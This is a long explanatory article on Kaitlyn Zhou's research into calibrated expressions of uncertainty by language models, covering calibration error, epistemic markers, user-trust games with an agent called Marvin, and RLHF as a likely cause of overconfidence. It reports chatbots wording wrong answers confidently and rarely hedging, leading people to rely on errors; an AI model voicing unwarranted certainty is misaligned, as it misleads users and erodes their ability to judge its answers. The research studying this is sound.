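# Kaitlyn Zhou on calibrated and honest expressions of uncertainty by language models

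## From calibrated probabilities to calibrated words, 2020–2023

Kaitlyn Zhou is a researcher in natural language processing and human-computer interaction. She studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, convey how sure they are of an answer. She and her co-authors argue that a model should express its uncertainty in words, and that confident words should accompany answers that are usually right. In her view, this works if people rely on the model when its answer is trustworthy and check the answer when it isn't.

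Zhou earned degrees in computer science and in human-centered design at the University of Washington, then did her doctorate at Stanford under the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky. On her website, she calls model overconfidence a key risk when people interact with language models. Her dissertation, *Broadening AI Access Through Human-Centered Natural Language Interfaces* (2025), has three lines of work. In the first, she studies how models interpret and produce expressions of certainty, and finds them poor at both. In the second, she proposes judging a model's language by the behavior it triggers in people. In the third, she looks for tasks and users that the field has overlooked. In April 2025, Zhou announced that she would become an assistant professor of information science at Cornell in August 2026. Late in 2025, she was a researcher at the AI company Together AI.

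### What calibration measures

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all answers:

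$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60% are right, and another 50 at 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, where zero would be perfect calibration.

A model can have a calibration error of zero and still be useless to its user. The model in the example got 55 of its 100 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 55%, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have told the right answers from the wrong ones. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared error between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), which penalizes this kind of uninformative caution as well as miscalibration.

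A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, so these probabilities are always available as a measure of its confidence. But as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, they are probabilities of strings of text. If a model could phrase the same claim in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even though all twenty agree. A person who says a vaccine will probably work is talking about the vaccine, not the sentence. This mismatch led to interest in verbalized confidence, which a model states in its output as a number or in words.

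### Three earlier attempts

The idea of calibrating a model's wording was two years old by then. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) called a chatbot linguistically calibrated if its expressions of doubt or confidence match the likelihood that its answers are right. They tested Facebook's BlenderBot, which answered under 5% of a set of trivia questions correctly but worded about 29% of its answers confidently.

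To fix this, they first trained a small network, the calibrator, to estimate from BlenderBot's internal states the probability that its answer was right. Then they retrained the chatbot so that a control signal could set the tone of a reply while mostly keeping its content. If the calibrator's probability was above 0.375, the chatbot answered confidently; otherwise it began with something like "I'm not sure, but". The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

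That is nearly a threefold gain, but most of the confident answers were still wrong. The number of confidently worded answers also fell from 1,062 to 72, out of 3,793. Mielke and colleagues call such a cut unavoidable for a chatbot with so little knowledge, which seems right. A bigger problem for claims of self-knowledge is that a calibrator given only BlenderBot's representation of the question did about as well as one that was also given the answer. Some of what the calibrator learned may have been which kinds of question are hard.

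Lin and colleagues dropped the separate calibrator and trained the model itself, OpenAI's GPT-3, to output a confidence level after each answer. They used about 10,000 training questions, all on addition, subtraction and closely related operations. For each question, the target confidence was GPT-3's own accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on different arithmetic questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". Its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.22, against 0.37 for the token probabilities of its answers and 0.34 for a fixed guess, so some of the skill carried over. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the fixed guess and worse than the token probabilities.

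The phrase "in words" also needs qualifying. In one version, GPT-3 gave its confidence on a five-step scale of words. The researchers first labelled the steps from "lowest" to "highest", then tried the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". They kept the names, which worked very slightly better. GPT-3 had learned a code with five symbols, so the experiment doesn't show how it would interpret a phrase like "I'm fairly sure".

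In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how much information about their own uncertainty Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, have available to convey. Their main result was that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions across a wide range of subjects, when the options were visible and lettered. This format avoids the paraphrase problem because each option is a single symbol. Given some worked examples, the models could also propose answers to open questions and judge with reasonable calibration whether those answers were true.

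The findings support the "mostly" in the title. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, the predictions were well calibrated on trivia like the training data but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs people prefer, looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers made their output probabilities less extreme with one fixed adjustment. The researchers also considered having the model state a percentage in plain language, but early trials showed no major gains, and they used a numerical output attached to the network instead.

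By early 2023 it was fairly clear that large models carried usable information about their own accuracy, and that training could get them to express some of it. But these studies had reduced confidence to a point on a scale. Zhou's first study of the subject starts from the fact that ordinary language conveys more than that.

### *Navigating the Grey Area*

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) studied how epistemic markers in a prompt affect a language model. Linguists use this term for phrases that show how committed a speaker is to a claim or where the claim comes from. "Wikipedia says it's Paris" names a source and leaves the listener to decide how much to trust it. "I think it's Paris" shows less commitment than "We know it's Paris", which also treats the matter as settled.

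Their typology, drawn from decades of work in linguistics, has one main division. Strengtheners express certainty ("I'm certain it's", "Undoubtedly it's"). Weakeners, also called hedges, express uncertainty ("Maybe it's", "I think it's"). Other features cut across that line:

- Factive verbs, such as "know" and "realize", presuppose that what follows is true. "He realizes that Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong for this reason, while "He believes that Madrid is the capital of France" is fine.
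- Evidential markers tell the listener where the information came from, with a named source ("Wikipedia says") or without one ("I was told").
- First-person pronouns can mark a claim as one person's view.

A single phrase can have several of these features. The researchers coded "Wikipedia says it's" as a weakener with a source, and "Wikipedia confirms it's" as a strengthener with a source and a factive verb.

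They assembled 50 templates from the linguistic literature, their own brainstorming and crowd workers' suggestions. They coded 31 as weakeners and 18 as strengtheners, and the remaining one is the bare "It's". They placed each template after a question, so that the model had to continue a text such as "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's", and counted the answer as right if a correct name appeared in the next ten tokens. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 questions about capital cities that they wrote themselves. To make scoring more reliable, they left out questions with long or rare answers, so a model had a decent chance of getting the remaining ones right.

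GPT-3's largest version, Davinci, was less accurate after strengtheners than after weakeners, averaging 40% and 47% respectively, and the difference was in the same direction on all four question sets. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". One might have expected the markers to make no difference, or the confident ones to help, since text by confident experts tends to contain right answers.

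Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five more OpenAI models. The percentages below are average accuracies, and those in the Davinci row are within a percentage point of the averages above.

| Model | Strengtheners | Weakeners | With factive verb | Without factive verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7 | 27.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 | 33.6 |
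| GPT-3 Davinci | 39.2 | 46.8 | 34.7 | 46.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 82.2 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

Weakeners score higher than strengtheners in five of the six models (the exception is Ada, the weakest), though the gap narrows to about three points by GPT-4. The last two columns matter more. Eleven of the 18 strengtheners contain a factive verb, and the researchers say that these verbs drive the effect. The averages support this: without those eleven, the remaining strengtheners average about 46% for Davinci and 83% for GPT-4, level with the weakeners. Three of the remaining seven cite evidence ("We can see in the textbook that it's"), which tended to help, so bare assertions of certainty may still lower accuracy on their own. Even so, it is safer to conclude from this experiment that presupposing the truth lowers accuracy than that expressing certainty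 does. The worst result also came from a factive verb: "We realize it's" scored 14% on capital cities, where many templates scored 100%, although it is a strange way to answer a quiz question.

A second experiment used numbers, so that factive verbs could not explain the results. The researchers wrote seven phrases with a slot for a percentage, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", and tried values from 0% to 100%. Accuracy did not track the percentage. On TriviaQA, "I'm 90% sure" preceded a right answer 57% of the time. Performance usually peaked between 70% and 90% and then fell. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the model gave the correct answer a lower probability after "100%" than after "90%". This is the better evidence that extreme certainty by itself hurts performance somewhat.

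The calibration errors they report for this experiment, between 0.30 and 0.50, are harder to interpret. The experimenters chose the percentages, so the error measures whether a model's accuracy changes to match a number it was given. A model that was 60% accurate whatever the number would score about 0.33.

### Do models copy how people use these phrases?

Zhou and colleagues first ruled out some simple explanations. A template's accuracy did not correlate with how unusual its wording was. Weakeners also did not make Davinci more confident in the right answer. When Davinci answered correctly, the probability it assigned to the right answer was slightly lower after weakeners on three of the four question sets, and the remaining probability was spread more evenly over the alternatives.

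Their preferred explanation is the training text. They searched the Pile, a popular public collection of such text, and counted markers in its section from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. Phrases of certainty, such as "I'm sure", "It must be" and "I know", were more common in questions (280 per million words) than in answers (104), while phrases of uncertainty were more common in answers (436) than in questions (222). The researchers read samples by hand and found that askers wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error" to admit that they didn't know something, and answerers used "I think this should work for you" to be polite. "100%" was also a poor sign of certainty. Of 100 samples containing it, 44 had it next to a negation ("I'm not 100% sure"), and only three used it to claim complete certainty.

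A model trained to continue text like this could plausibly learn the association between hedging and good answers without representing anything about confidence. The counts support the part of this inference about uncertainty much better than the part about certainty. "I know" makes up most of the certainty total, and without it the rate is about 34 per million words in questions and 35 in answers. "I'm sure" by itself appears at a rate of 17.5 in questions and 15.0 in answers. The uncertainty pattern holds up better, since hedges other than "I think", the most common one, are still about twice as frequent in answers. The link from text to behavior is a correlation, because nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away. The Pile is also only a stand-in for whatever text OpenAI's models were trained on.

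There is a larger limit on what the study can say about honest expressions of uncertainty. The researchers put the markers in the prompt. A model that answers badly after "We know it's" has shown how it reacts to a phrase, which is a different matter from choosing "We know it's" when it has good reason to. (Zhou's 2024 study turned to the confidence that models voice themselves.)

An appendix begins to examine markers that the model itself produces. The researchers showed GPT-3 about fifty worked examples in which a marker appeared or stayed absent depending on the model's own probability for the right answer, then tested it on 100 TriviaQA questions. When the examples taught it to hedge, its hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged ones 83%, so the hedge carried some information. When they taught it to express certainty, answers with a strengthener were right 80% of the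 time and those without one 79%, so the strengthener carried almost none. This was a small test of one older model, and even the hedging was only a little better calibrated than chance, but the difference between hedges and strengtheners is consistent with the paper's closing advice.

That advice appears in the ethics statement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that teaching models to express uncertainty when they are unsure, but not certainty when they are sure, "could be a safer design choice". They cite earlier studies in which people did worse with an AI's help than alone, apparently because they followed it when it was wrong, and they expect confident phrases to make this worse. They also warn against letting models produce unverified attributions. "Wikipedia says" was among the phrases that improved accuracy, but nobody had consulted Wikipedia, and a reader could not tell. Dropping the strengtheners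 would also leave every answer without a hedge as a plain statement, such as "The answer is Paris". Whether that is safe depends on how people interpret plain statements, which the 2023 study did not test because it had no human participants.

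## 2024: how models voice confidence and how people respond

The 2023 study left open which markers models choose for themselves and how people interpret an answer that has none. Zhou, Jena Hwang, Xiang Ren and Maarten Sap, who all worked with the Allen Institute for AI, took up both questions in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They recorded how nine chatbots worded their confidence, tested how people respond to such wording, and then looked in the chatbots' training for the source of their overconfidence.

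They queried the chatbots between June and November 2023, so the findings describe models available then: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude.

### The words models choose

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers asked each model 284 of them with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt was the bare question. Eight asked the model to explain its reasoning, 24 asked it to indicate how certain it was, and 16 asked for both.

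This study let models express confidence in their own words, whereas earlier studies had given them a fixed scale. The researchers read through replies, wrote search patterns for phrases expressing confidence or doubt, and checked samples by hand, repeating this six times until the patterns were over 90% accurate. They sorted the phrases into 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners. The most common were "I am confident" (4,585 times) and "I'm not sure" (2,338 times).

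| Prompt | Any marker | Strengthener | Weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Explain the reasoning | 16% | 3% | 3% |
| Indicate certainty | 71% | 24% | 15% |
| Both | 57% | 24% | 20% |
| Average without the bare question | 57% | 20% | 14% |

The models hardly ever expressed how sure they were unless asked. For the bare question, Zhou and colleagues give 5% in their text and 6% in their table. When asked, the models used strengtheners more often than weakeners. The strengthener and weakener columns don't add up to the first column because some phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", fall in between. These are called moderate markers in this reference.

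Of the 16 prompts that asked for both reasoning and certainty, half told the model to express certainty and half told it to express doubt, so a marker in those responses may only reflect the instruction. The 24 prompts that asked only for a certainty level mentioned both possibilities ("a hedge or a strengthener"), and the lean towards strengtheners was larger there, at 24% against 15%. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners, but Claude-2 was more balanced, and the small LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant used more weakeners.

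Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, did not remove the preference. Kadavath and colleagues had corrected an RLHF model's probabilities with a similar adjustment, but it doesn't seem to fix the wording.

The models' answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and those with a weakener 32%, where guessing would score 25%. The overconfidence rate, meaning the share of strengthened answers that were wrong, was 47%. Zhou and colleagues call this alarming, and it is for phrases like "I am certain". But the 21-point gap means that the markers carried some information, so a user who knew nothing about the subject would have done better to prefer the confident answers to the doubtful ones.

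A rough calculation from rounded numbers suggests that weakeners were more informative than strengtheners. Strengthened answers made up 20% of the total, 47% of them were wrong, and they accounted for 17% of all wrong answers. If the researchers averaged these figures in the same way, the models were right about 45% of the time overall. A strengthened answer was then about 8 points more likely than average to be right, and a weakened one about 13 points less likely. This is consistent with the small GPT-3 test in the 2023 paper, where hedges were informative and strengtheners almost useless.

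Liu and co-authors (2025) found in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* that the accuracy of answers using a given marker is consistent within one kind of data but not outside it, so these percentages shouldn't be read as the fixed meanings of phrases.

### A trivia game with an agent called Marvin

To study people's responses, the researchers built a game around an imaginary AI agent named Marvin. Participants had to name the capitals of countries. The researchers picked the hardest ones from a trivia website so that participants would have little knowledge of their own. For each question, a participant could rely on Marvin's answer or look up the capital later.

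In the first version, 25 people saw 106 questions, each with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", so they had to judge by the wording alone. They relied on strengtheners 89% of the time, on plain statements, such as "The answer is (A)", 86% of the time, and on weakeners 10% of the time.

People treat a plain statement almost exactly like "I'm sure". The 2023 advice to teach models to express doubt but not certainty can therefore work only if a model reserves plain statements for answers it has good reason to trust. Zhou and colleagues now recommend this. The models of 2023 did not do it, since about 94% of their unprompted answers had no marker of confidence or doubt, whether right or wrong.

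The design may have inflated the figure for plain statements, because each participant saw them mixed in with many marked replies, often openly doubtful ones. Next to "I'm not sure, maybe it's", a bare answer looks confident. A user whose chatbot never hedges doesn't see that contrast. Its absence probably wouldn't make people much more suspicious, but we can't tell from this experiment.

The results for single phrases show how people graded the wording:

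| Marvin's opening | Share of participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I know it's | 100% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I'm fairly confident it's | 72% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| It is probable it's | 24% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little, such as the one between "I'm confident it's" (92%) and "I am confident it's" (100%). Larger gaps are harder to dismiss, and "I'm pretty certain it's" scored 80%, well above "I'm pretty sure it's". Participants disagreed about phrases in the middle of the scale, and the researchers warn that heavy use of such phrases could confuse more than it clarifies. All participants were in the United States and all the phrases were in English. Hedging differs a good deal between languages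 and cultures, so the exact percentages probably would not hold elsewhere.

The other three versions of the game were interactive. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds each, saw Marvin's full answer, and learned after every round whether they had made a good choice. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero points.

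- The calibrated Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and weakeners for wrong ones, without exception.
- The overconfident Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30.
- The underconfident Marvin gave five right answers with weakeners during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated for the remaining 30.

With the calibrated Marvin, people made the right decision 97% of the time. In the early rounds they already relied on 94% of strengthened answers and 7% of weakened ones, so they didn't need the feedback to learn which to trust. After 20 rounds the figures were 99% and about 1%. This is a best case, because Marvin's stated confidence in effect always matched whether its answer was right, while an ordinary calibrated model would still get some of its confident answers wrong.

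The groups were small. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't making an effort. Because the experiment measures that same score, this raises all the accuracy figures. It may also have removed some of the people whom the overconfident Marvin misled most.

### Overreliance and the scoring rule

In the first 20 rounds with the overconfident Marvin, 66% of the strengthened answers were right, and participants relied on 81% of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people were "too reliant" and took more penalties than necessary. The game's own scoring rule suggests otherwise, although the paper does not make the calculation. If an answer is right with probability *p*, relying on it has an expected value of

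$$p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

Looking up the answer scores zero, so a player gains on average by relying on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Strengthened answers were right 66% of the time, so relying on one was worth +0.32 on average. A player who knew no capitals should have relied on all of them, so the 81% reliance rate was, if anything, too low.

Comparing 81% with 66% assumes that people should rely on a type of answer as often as it is right, which is a poor strategy here. Someone who relies on a random 66% of the strengthened answers gets only 66% of the expected gain from relying on all of them, because a random selection leaves out right and wrong answers at the same rate.

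By the same arithmetic, participants relied too much on the underconfident Marvin's weakened answers in the early rounds, although the researchers say they relied too little. Of these answers, 33% were right, and participants relied on 17%. Relying on one had an expected value of −0.34, so participants would have done best to rely on none.

"Overreliance" can mean relying on wrong answers, or relying on confidently worded answers more than their accuracy warrants. With the overconfident Marvin, participants did only the first. They accepted 73% of its confident wrong answers, but a person who followed every marker would have decided correctly in 15 of the first 20 rounds, or 75%, and participants averaged 76%. Marvin's wording was at fault, and participants had little chance of correcting for it.

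The stakes in the game are also unusually gentle. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points instead of one. Relying then pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At 66% accuracy, relying on an answer does more harm than good on average once a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. In many real decisions, the harm is greater than that. The game also awards nothing for looking an answer up, whereas outside the game a few minutes of searching usually yields the right answer. Behavior that was sensible with Marvin could therefore be reckless with a medical question. Marvin was also more reliable than the real chatbots, whose strengthened answers were right 53% of the time and would have averaged just +0.06 each under the game's rule.

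### What people do after a model has misled them

The stronger evidence of harm comes from the last 30 rounds, when every version of Marvin was calibrated. People who had met the underconfident Marvin decided correctly 98% of the time, matching those who had played with a calibrated agent from the start. People who had met the overconfident Marvin reached only 86%, because its five misleading answers continued to affect their decisions well after those answers stopped.

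Underconfidence also did harm while it lasted. Accuracy in the first 20 rounds was 66% with the underconfident Marvin, ten points lower than with the overconfident one. But people recovered from underconfidence, unlike overconfidence.

It is worth asking what kind of mistake makes up the 86%. The researchers report that participants in the overconfident version relied on nearly 10% of the weakened answers, none of which were right, and they read this as a sign that misuse of strengtheners had damaged people's understanding of weakeners too. That accounts for a small part of the loss. If about half the later answers were right, people must also have looked up nearly a fifth of the answers that were both confident and correct. So the lasting damage from overconfidence was mostly too little reliance. Zhou and colleagues come close to this when they warn that overconfident models could put people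 off later and better ones. (Zhou reused the game in later work to compare agents.)

A similar experiment had found much the same pattern using numbers instead of words. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a confidence percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome.

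One group saw only calibrated answers. Another saw ten calibrated answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more calibrated ones. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. Five right answers with low confidence reduced bets less than the five wrong ones did, but the two kinds of error reduced earnings by similar amounts. After the five answers, people gained 4.0 cents per round if the system had been overconfident and 4.2 if it had been underconfident, compared with 5.2 if there had been no miscalibration.

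Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. One error had no statistically clear effect on people's bets, but three did, and the effect levelled off after five. Late in the session, people had again become better at judging the answers, but their bets had hardly risen. When the confident errors were all in mathematics, or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other kind of question, though the drop was smaller.

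The two studies used different tasks and conveyed confidence in different ways, so their shared result is more credible than either small experiment would be alone. Both also gave immediate feedback after every answer. Most people who ask a chatbot a question never find out that the answer was wrong, so neither the loss of trust nor the correction can happen. In ordinary use, people may keep trusting an overconfident chatbot, as participants did with Marvin in the early rounds.

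### Training as the source of overconfidence

Zhou and colleagues attribute the 2023 models' tendency toward confident wording to RLHF and offer three pieces of evidence.

They first compared models at different stages of training. From OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they used a base model trained only to continue text, a model further trained on written instructions, and text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. They also compared the LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions. The models without RLHF produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while those with RLHF produced more strengtheners.

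This fits their explanation but does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The LLaMA-2 chat models had received both instruction training and RLHF, so either could be responsible. The GPT-3 comparison separates the two stages in principle, but OpenAI did not publish everything that changed between its models. LLaMA-2 7B also fits the explanation poorly, because its chat version went through the same kind of training and still preferred weakeners in the main experiment.

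Next they examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. A reward model is the part of RLHF that scores a model's outputs according to learned human preferences. They used it to score replies to questions about capitals, phrased with 30 common templates. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and those with weakeners −1.86.

Training on such scores would discourage expressions of doubt. It would also discourage expressions of certainty, because the largest gap is between plain statements and everything else. This fits well with the most striking result of the first experiment, that unprompted answers contained almost no markers. Such training would also produce more strengtheners than weakeners when a prompt demands one or the other. The main weakness of this explanation is that none of the nine chatbots was trained with this reward model, and their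 developers kept their own private.

Finally, the researchers examined the preference data used to train that reward model, in which one text in each pair is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People were biased against expressions of doubt, but did not favor expressions of certainty as the researchers had expected. Strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and weakeners were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% versus 4.47%). In direct comparisons, people chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones.

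The difference is also small, at about half a percentage point in the overall counts. A small bias could still matter, since RLHF repeatedly pushes a model towards whatever scores higher, and the reward model's penalty for weakeners was large. A more serious problem is that hedged answers tend to be less accurate. In the researchers' own experiment, the models were right 32% of the time with a weakener and 53% with a strengthener. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject hedged texts more often. Counting phrases in chosen and rejected texts cannot show whether annotators dislike doubt or wrong answers. Testing this would require pairs of texts that make the same claim and differ only in the marker.

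RLHF is a plausible reason why the models rarely express doubt, and the reward scores are the best evidence for it, but the paper does not establish that RLHF is the cause. Swapping the labels on some preference pairs might reduce overconfidence, but the researchers caution that it could also introduce new biases that nobody has looked for. They would rather have developers stop treating human habits as the target and choose wording that makes people think before they rely on an answer.

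### When a model should hedge

Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being prompted and state answers plainly only when they are confident. This is easy to defend because few users will think to ask a chatbot for "a hedge or a strengthener", and those who don't will probably take a plain answer as a confident one.

How a model should use moderate markers, on which people split, is less clear. When 52% of participants rely on "I'm pretty sure it's", all participants may have understood it as moderate confidence and differed only in how much risk they accepted. Or half may have heard "sure" and the other half "not quite sure". The marker conveyed the same meaning to everyone only in the first case. Participants chose between relying on the answer and looking it up, and those choices don't show which case occurred.

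How confident a model should be before it stops hedging depends on the stakes, by the same arithmetic as before. If a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good, as in Marvin's game, wording that invites reliance is justified for anything above 50%. If a wrong answer does twenty times as much harm, as it might with the dose of a drug, the threshold is about 95%. A model that says "I'm confident" at 90% would therefore be dangerous for a nurse to rely on, even though the same wording would be fine in a pub quiz.

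## 2024–2025: measuring what people do with a model's words

Matching a model's words to its accuracy does not guarantee that people will use them safely. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that two equally well-calibrated models can lead people to rely on them to different degrees. They want developers to measure this reliance, as well as calibration, before releasing a model.

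Dan Jurafsky and Nouha Dziri joined the four researchers behind the Marvin game for this work. The preprint by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describes three experiments with 50 people each, while the published paper covers nine user studies with 450 participants.

### The same words from different agents

Each person in these experiments plays the trivia game with several agents in one sitting. People differ a lot in how they interpret a phrase like "I'm pretty sure", and averaging out those differences could take thousands of participants. Comparing each person's choices across agents largely avoids the problem.

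As in the first Marvin game, participants see only the opening of a reply before deciding whether to rely on the answer. The points work as they did with Marvin, and participants know that the points don't affect their pay. The markers are those the nine chatbots in the earlier study produced most often. Afterwards, participants rate each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness on five-point scales and say whether they would work with it again.

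The researchers left out plain statements because people rarely override them, although those chatbots mostly answered that way when unprompted.

In the experiment that best tests the main claim, a confident agent and an unconfident agent answer the same 30 geography questions. Both use moderate markers, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", for 20 answers. For the other ten, the confident agent uses strengtheners and the unconfident agent uses weakeners.

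| | Confident agent | Unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 95.2% | – |
| Reliance on moderate markers | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Reliance on weakeners | – | 9.6% |
| Rated competence (out of 5) | 3.35 | 2.45 |
| Would work with it again | 74% | 39.8% |

(The preprint's text gives 49% and 54% for the moderate markers instead of the 52.4% and 57.4% in its table. The gap is five points either way.)

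So people relied more on moderate markers from the agent they considered less competent. This is reasonable, because "I'm pretty sure" seems to express doubt when it comes from someone who often says "I'm certain", but is the strongest endorsement that someone who never goes further will give. Zhou and colleagues point out that listeners adapt to human speakers in a similar way. But it is a problem for calibration. Even if "I'm pretty sure" comes with a right answer 60% of the time from both agents, so that both are calibrated on that phrase, people treat it differently depending on who uses it.

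The evidence for the five-point gap is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a t-test with 1,998 degrees of freedom, which matches two sets of 1,000 random resamples of the data rather than 50 people. Almost any difference will be significant if resamples are counted as observations. A cruder check, treating the 1,000 decisions about each agent's moderate markers as independent, gives the gap a standard error of about 2.2 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

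Context affects reliance, but much less than the markers themselves do. Reliance differed by about 85 points between strengtheners and weakeners. Over all 30 questions, participants relied on about 67% of the confident agent's answers and 41% of the unconfident agent's, because the confident agent used strengtheners where the other used weakeners. A developer who wanted to change how much people rely on a model would therefore start with its choice of markers.

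Subject matter had a somewhat larger effect than the agent's usual confidence. In another experiment, participants met five agents, each answering questions in one subject. They relied on answers with moderate markers 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 49.6% in law. For answers with weakeners, the rates were 14.6% and 7.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, although a language model answers by continuing text. Another possibility is that participants trusted the mathematics and law agents equally but relied more on the mathematics agent because its answers were harder to check. Anyone can look up what *ajiva* means in Jainism, but checking whether a polynomial satisfies Eisenstein's criterion takes some algebra.

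### Where the 30% comes from

According to its published abstract, *REL-A.I.* found that polite greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" lead people to see a model as more competent and, in turn, to rely on it 30% more.

The preprint's results don't support this as a claim about the effect of a greeting. In that experiment, two agents used the same markers, but one began a random half of its replies with a greeting. Greetings raised reliance by 1.68% on average. "I'm happy to help!" raised it most, by 2.87%, while "I'm here to help." raised it by only 0.13%. Ratings rose more, by 33% for warmth and 8% for competence.

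The researchers got the 30% figure by grouping participants by how competent they found the greeting agent relative to the other one, then comparing reliance between the groups. This is a correlation, because the experiment randomized the greetings but could not randomize people's opinions. People may rely more on an agent they think is competent, but participants gave their ratings after the game, so those who had relied on an agent a lot may also have rated it higher to be consistent.

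The preprint's reported correlation of 0.96 between perceived competence and reliance overstates how closely the two are related. In its regression analysis, competence explains 33% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. The higher figure probably comes from averaging within groups, which hides most of the variation between people.

Adding a greeting should therefore raise reliance by perhaps one to three points. That is still undesirable, because a greeting doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

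### Overreliance risk in four languages

Whether people rely too much on a model's answers depends on how often those answers are right, so measuring reliance alone isn't enough. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) added error rates to the measurements of reliance.

They first had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, five worded with certainty and five with uncertainty, so that the models would use epistemic markers. Annotators with native-level fluency then sorted GPT-4o's markers into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on those judgments sorted the Llama models' markers.

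GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the habits linguists have documented. Weakeners made up 59% of its markers in Japanese, while strengtheners made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

For the reliance study, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 geography trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, and again saw only the opening of each reply. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced so few weakeners in it.

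They then defined overreliance risk as the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{person relies} \mid \text{strengthener}) \times P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

For GPT-4o, the risk is 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47% in English and 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72% in Japanese, where the second factor is the overconfidence rate. So out of 100 answers with a strengthener, a person would accept about seven wrong ones in English and twelve in Japanese.

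| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Overconfidence rate | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

The risk in Japanese is 1.57 times the risk in English. Reliance is 1.19 times as high and the overconfidence rate is 1.32 times as high, so the model's errors contribute more to the difference than people's behavior does. In French, people relied on strengtheners less than in English, and the risk was higher only because more of the answers were wrong.

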